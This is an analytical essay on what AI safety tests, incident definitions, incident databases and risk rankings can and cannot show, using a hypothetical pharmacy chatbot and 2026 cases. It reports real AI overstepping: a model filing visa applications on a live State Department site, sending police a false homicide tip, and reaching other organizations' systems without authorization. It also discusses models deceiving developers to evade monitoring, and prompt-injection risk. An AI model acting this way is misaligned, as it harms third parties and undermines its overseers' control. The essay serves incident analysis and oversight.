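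The premise about acceptable risk is the only one that no test could settle. Someone has to decide how many wrong dosages are tolerable, and for whose benefit. People easily overlook this decision because "safe" sounds like something a tester could measure. A finding of "no *serious* failure" often already depends on part of this decision, because someone had to decide which failures were serious.

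No product meets such a standard, and people still call medicines safe, as the managers could point out. But medicines must now meet demanding requirements. Kaur points out that early drug approvals treated an absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but came to require that they be large enough to support the claim and follow a plan registered in advance. The pharmacy could likewise support its premises one at a time, for example by having a pharmacist read a sample of the responses the grader approved, or by hiring people to attack the chatbot.

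Without that work, the managers can still draw the weaker conclusion that this version of the chatbot, with these settings, gave no response that the graders recognized as a serious failure, and that its rate of recognizable failures on prompts of this kind is probably below 3/n. If it did better than another chatbot on the same test, they can report that too. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that covers the safety of robots, similarly states that accident-free trials support claims within the tested conditions but "cannot establish zero risk".

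Some evaluators already state the limits of their results. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It called the finding encouraging but "not sufficient to conclude" that models would never do so in real conditions, because the models might have known they were being tested and the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

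A test that finds no privacy leaks is still useful evidence that a chatbot doesn't leak often, even though it can't show that the chatbot never does. If the chatbot had been giving out customers' addresses in one conversation out of fifty, a test with a thousand realistic conversations would almost certainly have caught it.

### What a failed test shows

A defender of benchmarks can also argue that they are valuable mainly for the failures they find. One genuine disclosure proves that a chatbot can reveal an address, even though no number of clean trials could prove that it never will. GPT-4-0314's 84% is strong evidence of a weakness even if no customer would write prompts like those. This is presumably what MLCommons means by "negative predictive power", and it is a good reason to run tests that could never certify anything as safe.

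Automated graders can mark an acceptable response as a failure, so somebody should read the response before drawing conclusions. This isn't always possible. MLCommons doesn't let developers see which responses failed AILuminate's official test, because that would reveal the secret prompts. A developer with a disappointing grade has to use the practice prompts to look for the problem.

A genuine failure also doesn't show how common the problem is. Kaur calculates what one failure in 520 prompts would indicate, and the answer depends on which failure rates are being compared. Testers should expect about five failures if the true rate is 1% and about three if it is 0.5%. Between those two rates, one failure favors the lower by about 7 to 1, and a result with no failures would favor it by about 14 to 1. If the true rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, one failure favors the higher rate by about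 1.5 to 1, while a clean result would favor the lower by only about 1.3 to 1.

One leaked address in 520 attempts can prove that a chatbot leaks while also suggesting that it does so fairly rarely. The pharmacy would have to decide whether the existence of leaks or their rate matters more. It would mostly want to know the rate for something like an occasional rude reply, but if the chatbot revealed a patient's HIV prescription, one leak might be enough to keep it offline until someone had found the cause.

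## What counts as an incident, and what a record of one shows

When a chatbot leaks an address in a test, the testers know it happened because they have the output. A claim that something happened outside a test needs its own evidence, from a witness or a log. A risk category doesn't provide that evidence, because anyone can write one without having seen any harm. People who agree on what happened may still disagree about whether it was an "incident", because the official definitions differ.

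### Twenty visa applications

An event from 2026 is a good test of these definitions. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. A department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that one application arrived in May and 19 in August, that the department processed none of them, and that there was no breach of its systems.

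Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), is less specific. It lists four kinds of behavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request, and judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, called the cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

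### How the definitions differ

The AI Incident Database has the broadest of the main definitions of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system, so an allegation or a near miss is enough to qualify.

The OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system actually led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms on its list, such as injury or a violation of human rights. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has a similar list, but most of the harms must be more severe: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

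California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, instead defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
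- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the Act set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

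| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | Nobody, but anyone may submit a case | None |
| OECD | Yes | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Yes, except for deception | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
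| RAISE Act, same definition | Yes, except for deception | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |

Neither the EU's definition nor California's is stricter in every case. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommended the wrong dose and one customer died, that would meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. It probably wouldn't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody lost control of the model and one death does not count as a catastrophe. If a frontier model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring and hurt nobody, California might require a report, but the EU's definition would not apply.

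Oddly, the EU's list requires harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment to be serious, but its clause on fundamental rights has no such condition. If the leak of the Spanish engineer's phone number broke EU data protection law, it could arguably be a "serious incident", even though it led to only a few misdirected calls and messages.

### Which duties apply now

As of December 2026, only some of these duties are in force. SB 53 has applied since January. The RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

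The deadlines in the table come from Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers providers of high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for those systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect before those dates. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

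After Anthropic's disclosures, the US federal government's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that this was "not optional". But as Curi and colleagues point out, it did not explain how it would enforce the rule or what the penalties would be. It also did not define "incident", so a company that wanted to comply would have to guess how serious an event must be before it has to be reported.

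### Whether the visa applications qualify

Whether this case counts as an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition is arguable. An AI system was clearly involved, but it isn't obvious that 20 incomplete forms came close to harming anyone. They might have if staff had spent hours on them or the model had used a real person's details, but the public accounts mention neither. Another of Anthropic's cases, in which a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, is easier to classify as near harm because the tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

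The false visa applications don't meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident unless some harm comes to light. The definition covers breaches of the law, but only of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights, and rules against false visa applications mainly protect the government's procedures. The applications fit better with what the OECD calls an AI hazard, something that could plausibly lead to an incident.

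The EU's definition excludes them for the same reason. If the event had caused more harm, the harder question would be whether the AI Act applied at all. The Act exempts testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and a practice exercise that ends up on a live government website isn't clearly either.

Under SB 53, only the clause about deception could apply, since nobody was hurt. The model sent false applications to a government department, but the clause covers deceiving the *developer*, and no public account describes the model hiding anything from Anthropic. The clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to see in this case. Whether the event qualifies would become arguable if the transcripts showed that the model had disguised its actions to get past Anthropic's monitors. The result would be the same under the RAISE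 Act if it were in force.

A fifth definition fits the event much better. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". Hoefer describes this as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. That seems right, although a company could dispute whether the actions were "significant" or argue that a practice page that fails to load isn't a control.

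So an event that helped prompt a federal reporting mandate was probably not reportable under the California law already in force. That law was written to address catastrophes, and a definition suited to those will miss many smaller events. An event that falls outside the definition may still be harmful, and its exclusion doesn't mean the law is badly written.

None of the definitions determines how many incidents occurred. The 20 applications could count as one incident with a single cause, two incidents in different months, or 20 separate incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

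### Whether near misses should count

The visa case is a good argument for recording near misses. Whether the applications caused harm depended partly on what the State Department did with them. If a clerk had processed one, the model's behavior and the lesson for Anthropic's engineers would have been the same, but under a definition that depends on harm, the two cases would be different kinds of event. According to Sidhu and colleagues, other high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

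The main objection is that almost any strange output *could* have caused harm to someone. If the law required a report of each one, authorities might receive more reports than they could read, and the serious ones would be harder to find. Companies might also write less candidly if their reports could become evidence in a lawsuit.

One compromise is to require prompt reports of serious harm and to collect near misses through a separate channel meant for learning. The federal guidance partly does this by defining a "control near-miss" separately and, according to Hoefer, setting up ways for developers to share such cases with the agencies. It is not yet clear how many developers will share them voluntarily.

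### What a database record establishes

A record in an incident database establishes that someone alleged an event and that an editor thought it met the database's definition. How much more a reader should believe depends on the sources, and these vary a lot even within one database. In September 2026, the homepage of the AI Incident Database listed these cases, among others:

| Case | Source shown | What remains unclear |
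|---|---|---|
| An AI scribe added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record | News report based on an interview with the patient | Whether the software misheard, and whether the doctor checked the note |
| A man used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three children in Zürich | News report on the indictment | Whether the chatbot's answers made any difference |
| A former Californian police officer used a license-plate reader system to track a woman | Prosecutor's press release about a guilty plea | Whether the system lacked a safeguard that would have stopped him |

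A guilty plea is strong evidence that the officer did something wrong, but not that the system malfunctioned, since it may have worked as its designers intended. The indictment in the Zürich case is an accusation, and even if every detail is true, the attacker might have done the same without ChatGPT. In the scribe's case, the patient's account is good evidence of her distress but can't show where the error came from. To find that out, an investigator would want to compare the recording of the appointment with the software's draft and the doctor's edits.

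The editors put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in many of the database's titles to signal doubt, but these words are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The case with the guilty plea has "reportedly" in its title. A similar case about a police lieutenant in Kansas has neither word, although the source shown is a local news story about his arrest. That story dates from 2022, but the database added it in September 2026, so a reader who sorted records by the date of the report could misplace the event by four years.

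A category label adds nothing to this evidence. One person could file the scribe's error under "false or misleading information", and another could file it in a second database under "lack of capability or robustness". If both had read only the same news story, the two records would have a single source.

In the visa case, different parts of the account come from different people:

| Statement | Who made it | What could confirm it |
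|---|---|---|
| The model filed one application in May and 19 in August | A State Department official, describing what Anthropic had reported | The department's own logs |
| The department processed none of them | The same official | The department's case records |
| The practice form failed to load | Hoefer | The transcripts of the test |
| The impact was minimal | Anthropic | Checks by the affected agencies |
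| The use was fraudulent | The Super Intelligence Force | The transcripts, and a legal ruling |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic made the product, investigated the incident and wrote the report. This matters more for some statements than for others. A company has little reason to invent 20 embarrassing visa applications, so its admission is fairly credible, but it has an obvious interest in describing the impact as minimal. The government may have wanted to look tough when it chose the word "fraudulent", which implies an intention to deceive. A database could accurately record all five statements and still not establish cause, fault or severity.

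Better report forms would help a little. Sidhu and colleagues found that under the European Commission's template, the initial report needs only a likely cause, and the root cause is left for a final report. This is sensible because people rarely know the cause in the first few days, but readers then need to check which report a database used. The template also has an end date field but doesn't define when an incident ends. For the false medical record, this could be when the company fixed its software or when somebody corrected the patient's file.

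### What it means when there is no record

People also draw conclusions from the absence of records. A vendor may point out that nobody has recorded an incident involving its product. How strongly this suggests that the product is safe depends on how likely a record would be if the product had caused harm.

Suppose each harm has a 1% chance of being recorded in a database, independently of the others. The probability that 100 harms all go unrecorded is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows how this probability changes with the chance of recording, and how far an empty database should shift the odds from "100 harms" toward "no harms".

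| Chance that each harm leaves a record | Chance that 100 harms leave none | Shift toward "no harms" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.6% | About 170 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.003% | About 38,000 to 1 |

The last column is 1 divided by the probability in the middle column, because a product that caused no harm would certainly leave no record of harm, assuming nobody files a false report. An empty database is therefore always some evidence of safety, but it is very weak evidence when the recording rate is 1% or less.

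The calculation also assumes that harms go unrecorded independently, which is often false. If nobody reads a product's logs, all 100 harms go unrecorded together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone is monitoring the product and, if so, a 10% chance that they record each harm. The probability of no record after 100 harms is then about 50%, and the shift is about 2 to 1 instead of 38,000 to 1. A reader should therefore find out whether anyone was monitoring the product before doing this calculation.

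Members of Congress sought this kind of information in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. If no logs were collected, or nobody reviewed them, Congress could learn almost nothing from a lack of earlier warnings.

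### When silence is informative

A lack of reported incidents is useful evidence when people know how well the search for harms works. The same cybersecurity tests are an example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January.

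Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence, partly because the four known cases served as a check on the method. But with only four cases, a search that catches just 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding them all (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known incidents may also have been easier to find than one that nobody knew about.

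The result also applied only to severe incidents. According to Rijo, Anthropic looked for those first and found the unintended actions it reported in October when it later looked for milder cases. So in September, the lack of a public record of Claude filing government forms was poor evidence that it hadn't done so.

Automated monitoring alone is unlikely to catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study could not count incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Some harms are hard for victims to recognize. A customer who feels ill after taking a wrong dose recommended by a pharmacy's chatbot may blame the underlying illness instead.

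A legal duty to report makes the absence of a report stronger evidence that nothing happened, but only for events that the duty covers. If California's Office of Emergency Services had received no report about the visa applications, that would show very little, because SB 53 probably didn't require one. The duty also has to fall on someone who can observe the harm. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble observing incidents. They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

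Reporting deadlines don't help much if they start only when a company discovers an incident, and they never start for a company that never looks for incidents. In the Philadelphia case, a model sent the false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. According to Hoefer, the police criticized a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before discovery, so even a 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have made little difference.

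Finally, a reader needs to know how much people have used the product. Suppose the pharmacy fears that its chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000, and that its staff would record 5% of the resulting harms. If the fear is correct, the pharmacy should expect 0.05 records after 1,000 conversations, with a 95% chance of none. After 100,000 conversations it should expect five, with a 0.7% chance of none, so an empty log would be good evidence against the feared rate.

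The 5% matters as much as the number of conversations, and the pharmacy shouldn't just guess it. It could mix 100 made-up transcripts with harmful answers into the ones its staff review and count how many they catch. This would measure only the staff's review, since a made-up transcript has no patient who might complain. But if they caught none of the 100, the pharmacy would know that its empty log was weak evidence that there had been no harmful answers.

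## What incident counts show about frequency and priority

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. This increase doesn't by itself show that AI was becoming more dangerous, because it could also have come from people using AI more or from journalists paying more attention to its failures.

### Three quantities in one count

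Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities, which a formula can separate:

N = E × h × r

N is the number of records. E is exposure, the number of occasions when the harm could have occurred. The harm rate, h, is the average number of harms per occasion, and r is the average number of records per harm. Usually r is far below 1 because most harms go unrecorded, but duplicate records can push it above 1 for a famous case.

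Suppose a database has 100 records about a chatbot in one year and 200 in the next. Any of these changes would explain it:

| | Conversations | Harms per million conversations | Records per harm | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 20 million | 100 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Second year, if the chatbot got worse | 10 million | 200 | 0.1 | 200 |
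| Second year, if reporting improved | 10 million | 100 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Second year, if the chatbot got much safer | 40 million | 25 | 0.2 | 200 |

In the last row, each conversation is four times safer than in the first year, and the count has still doubled.

Use grew quickly in the period TIME described. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million a year later, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. But dividing the database's incident total by the number of ChatGPT users wouldn't give a harm rate, since the database also covers facial recognition, cars and much else, and r was probably changing too.

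How hard editors search also affects r. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 records that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. Atherton, who wrote it for the database, had been searching news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Of the 22 new records about scams using fake video or audio, at least nine came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several described events from 2023 and 2024. The searches improved the database but also raised its totals for earlier years.

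Percentages have the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which sorts the database's records by category, found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share for lack of capability or robustness fell. That fall doesn't show that AI systems became more robust. If a database recorded 50 robustness failures in each of two years while other incidents rose from 50 to 150, the share of robustness failures would fall from 50% to 25%. The Initiative asks readers to treat its trends as indicative.

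### A method for separating them

Mengesha and colleagues start by writing a question precise enough to answer with a count. It specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe (SORT). For self-driving cars, they ask how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur each calendar year per million miles that autonomous vehicles drive on US public roads. An analyst using this format has to choose a denominator before looking at any incidents.

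The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A range from experts, if no public figures support even a rough estimate.
4. No estimate at all, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

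The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence to have in the result. Finally, the analyst compares the trends, which gives one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or too close to flat, the question is "unclassifiable". The names describe only the directions of the trends, so a "receding" harm could still injure more people than an "escalating" one.

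The car example shows why it is worth calculating a rate as well as a count. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

The crash figures come from a US regulator, though it warns that one crash can appear in several reports. The mileage is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues had to extrapolate the 2025 figure from the mileage of one company, Waymo, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of those estimates would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both below 9.4, so the rate falls with either one. This doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers, which would need a comparison with human drivers' crashes.

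### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case is harder because nobody publishes the number they want, which is the number of conversations in which someone in the US seeks support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

They estimated this in three steps. First, they used ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the US to calculate that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the response was bad: 60% of the time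 until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

The result is "mitigating" because exposure rose while the rate fell. But the total number of bad conversations still rose by an estimated 1.6 million from the year before. Someone judging whether a chatbot has become safer to talk to would look at the rate, while a health service planning its crisis lines would look at the total. Neither number measures how many people came to harm or how many the good responses helped.

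The 0.60 for 2024 is an assumption, though the table makes it look like the result of two independent measurements. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied 4 million conversations by 60% to get 2.4 million, so dividing 2.4 million by 4 million returns the same 60%. The 0.33 is an average of the three assumed percentages, weighted by each month's chatbot use. The number of users and the 0.15% affect the totals but barely change the rate.

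The fall in the rate depends on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to elicit bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the true rate in 2024 may have been far below 60%. If it was 6%, there were 240,000 bad conversations that year rather than 2.4 million.

The *change* in the rate could still be about right if the tests overstate the rate by the same factor in both years. There is some evidence for this. In OpenAI's automated test, the October 2025 model gave bad responses 9% of the time, compared with 23% for the August version. That is a 61% reduction, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated for real conversations. But when clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, the default model for most of the two years, they found only 52% fewer bad responses. The percentages that Mengesha and colleagues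 used imply a reduction of 87%. With the clinicians' figure, and assuming that use grew steadily, the rate for 2025 would be between 0.4 and 0.5.

Extending one company's figures to every chatbot is another weak point. ChatGPT's share of users fell to around 60% by the end of 2025. If the other 40% of conversations had stayed at a rate of 0.60 all year, the combined rate would be about 0.44. Mengesha and colleagues also note that most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, who are heavy users of companion apps that tend to agree with them. An average across all chatbots could fall even if those apps got worse.

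Even with all of these corrections, the rate is lower in 2025 than in 2024. The decline is therefore more believable than any of the numbers in the table, provided that OpenAI's tests reflect a real improvement.

### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues give their classification a weight of 58.6%. To calculate this, they assigned harm estimates an uncertainty factor of two, which means a 95% chance that the true number is between half and twice the estimate. They assigned exposure estimates a factor of 1.5. They then used a computer to draw random values from these ranges many times and recorded which trajectory each draw produced.

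With their inputs, exposure rose and the rate fell in about 82% of the draws. They then lower the weights if the direction of a trend is in doubt, which leaves 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer.

The score also depends heavily on uncertainty factors that the researchers call rough estimates. With a factor of three for harm, it would drop to about 39%. However, the method draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. If the number of users is wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and the error will mostly cancel out of the rate. Drawing them independently therefore overstates that part of the uncertainty.

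### Duplicates and composite stories

Mengesha and colleagues also searched two incident databases for cases that matched their question. The matching cases give a minimum for the amount of harm and show how misleading the raw counts would have been.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching records | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: harms those records appeared to describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
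| OECD monitor: matching records | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, recorded harm increases at least five-thousandfold, and nearly all of that increase comes from two composite stories, which are articles about a general pattern rather than a single event. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The software that assessed the records seems to have counted that number as harm, but it measures exposure, since many of those users presumably got a good response. Three of the other records for 2025 described safety tests, in which no user was at risk.

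The OECD's monitor has more duplicates. It collects news automatically and processes it in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event can become separate incidents if they are published further apart. A death, the lawsuit a month later and the settlement a year after that could count as three incidents. This partly explains why the monitor listed 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database had 1,460, although the two also define incidents differently. Cleaning reduced the monitor's 77 matches for 2025 to three cases.

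Duplicates inflate some categories more than others because they are more common for stories that journalists return to. A teenager's death leads to years of coverage, while a wrong credit score usually gets none, so a category's rank by number of records partly reflects how newsworthy its incidents are.

Deliberate harms are even harder to assess, because attackers don't report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could classify only two of their five cases, the cars and the self-harm conversations. For investment scams that use deepfakes, estimates based on the AI Incident Database ranged from 23 to 970,166 victims in 2025. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but older research suggests that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. Nobody knows how many people the scammers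 approached. Leaving three cases unclassified is more useful than reporting a confident trend based on the same data, because it shows which figures somebody would need to collect.

### Harms that leave few records

Even accurate rates would not be enough to decide which risks deserve attention first, because priority also depends on how bad each harm is and how much anyone can do about it. Some serious harms may also never appear as incidents.

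In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers 2015 to 2025, the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm never has more than three reported incidents in a year. Yet in their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found two risks from that domain among the five that experts rated most severe:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
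|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts were considering a future without additional safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

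The two sources are consistent. Nobody would submit a race between AI developers to an incident database, because a race has no specific date or victim. If the race led a company to release a faulty product, the database would list the fault. The MIT AI Incident Tracker states that its severity ratings, which apply to single incidents, do not capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. For these risks, r is close to zero however much harm there is.

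This also means the incident record can't support the experts' estimates. The order of the five risks is weak evidence even of what the experts believe, because the first and fifth differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and sorting by the chance of catastrophe would move competitive dynamics from second place to fourth.

The order changes again if the question is which risk to address first. Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by about ten percentage points to 7%, while the estimate for environmental harm, which wasn't in the top five, is 12%. A government could reasonably put competitive dynamics first because the experts seem to think that action would help a lot, or environmental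 harm first because so much risk would remain, and a single ranked list can't show both priorities.

### Checking a ranked list against incidents

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked taxonomy that companies use to decide which security risks to deal with first. OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition, published in August, as including new research "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents". *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares the list with those incidents in detail. Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson, who wrote the paper, lead the OWASP project, so they were checking their own list. However, they published most of their data, and their main finding is unfavorable to the list.

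The expert ranking came from a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored the importance of 20 candidate risks. For the incident ranking, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from public databases, of which 6,639 had usable labels. They categorized each record by a vote of three language models. They then used a statistical model to correct the counts for classification errors and rank the categories by estimated frequency.

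Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large differences in rank more than small ones. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement may be no better than chance, or it may be moderate. The interval is wide partly because only 17 of the 20 risks could be compared.

Sensitive information disclosure was near the top of both rankings. These were the five largest disagreements, with 90% intervals in brackets:

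| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an AI system's persistent memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through tool connections | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

### How good the incident ranking is

The incident ranking is only as reliable as the labels on the records. Precision, the share of records in a category that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many AI systems use to look up documents.

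Recall, the share of a category's true cases that the classifier finds, matters as well. A rough correction combines the two:

true cases ≈ labeled cases × precision / recall

If the classifier puts 100 records in a category with a precision of 13% and finds half of the true cases, the corrected count is 100 × 0.13 / 0.5 = 26. Correcting for low precision lowers the count, and correcting for low recall raises it. Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections, which makes sense only if their recall is even lower than their precision.

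The correction is least reliable for the 342 records from AIAAIC, the repository of AI incidents in the media. Nobody measured the classifier's precision on these records, so the model starts from an average of 50%. Nobody had measured recall on them for 16 of the 20 categories either, and there the model uses about 1%. On those assumptions, each labeled news story counts as about 50 real cases (0.5 / 0.01). Misinformation's second place depends largely on this part of the data.

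The models' consensus also placed 2,394 records, more than a third, out of scope, including cases of biased hiring tools and facial recognition errors. These harms are real, but they don't involve a weakness in a language model. But Lambros and Wilson also state that the classifier behind their ranking assigns every record to a category, with none left out of scope. They don't reconcile the two statements. If the second is right, the counts for the most crowded categories include many irrelevant cases.

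Overlapping categories also affect the ranking. A political deepfake fits three of the 20 categories, and whichever one the classifier assigns moves up. The reference labels are uncertain too, because one of the project's authors labeled all 1,200 records alone and overrode the models' labels on 553. In a separate check on 46 incidents collected by another OWASP group, the classifier reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

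### Why neither ranking refutes the other

Even with perfect labels, the two rankings would measure different things. The practitioners scored how important each risk is, which can include how much damage an attack might do and how hard it is to prevent. The incident ranking estimates how often a kind of problem gets into public databases. It doesn't measure severity, and it doesn't divide the counts by a total, such as the number of systems in use.

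About 95% of the records came from vulnerability databases, where researchers and companies publish software flaws. Most of the records therefore aren't incidents in the ordinary sense, since someone may fix a flaw before anybody exploits it. The number of records for a type of flaw depends partly on how many people are looking for it and partly on whether flaws of that type get a public notice.

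Prompt injection's low rank has several plausible explanations. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies know about these attacks and defend against them, so few succeed. Alternatively, victims may not notice the attacks, analysts may file them under the data that the attacker stole, or the experts may overrate the danger. The right decision depends on the explanation. If defenses are keeping the number down, cutting their budget would be a mistake, but if the experts are wrong, cutting it would free up money for something else. To find out, somebody would need to know how many attacks companies face (E in the formula) and how many get through (h).

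A low count for a newer risk may reflect only how new it is. Many AI systems have only recently gained persistent memory or connections to outside tools, so attacks on them have had little time to reach a database. Lambros and Wilson argue that expert judgment should count for more with these risks, which is reasonable for a list meant to warn people. But someone could use the same argument to defend any prediction, whatever the evidence, so it should carry less weight as years pass without incidents.

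The experts ranked misinformation low when voting on a list of security risks. Many of the recorded misinformation cases are deepfakes, which a company can't prevent by securing its own software, so the low rank doesn't show that the experts think misinformation is rare. An election official would have good reason to rank it much higher.

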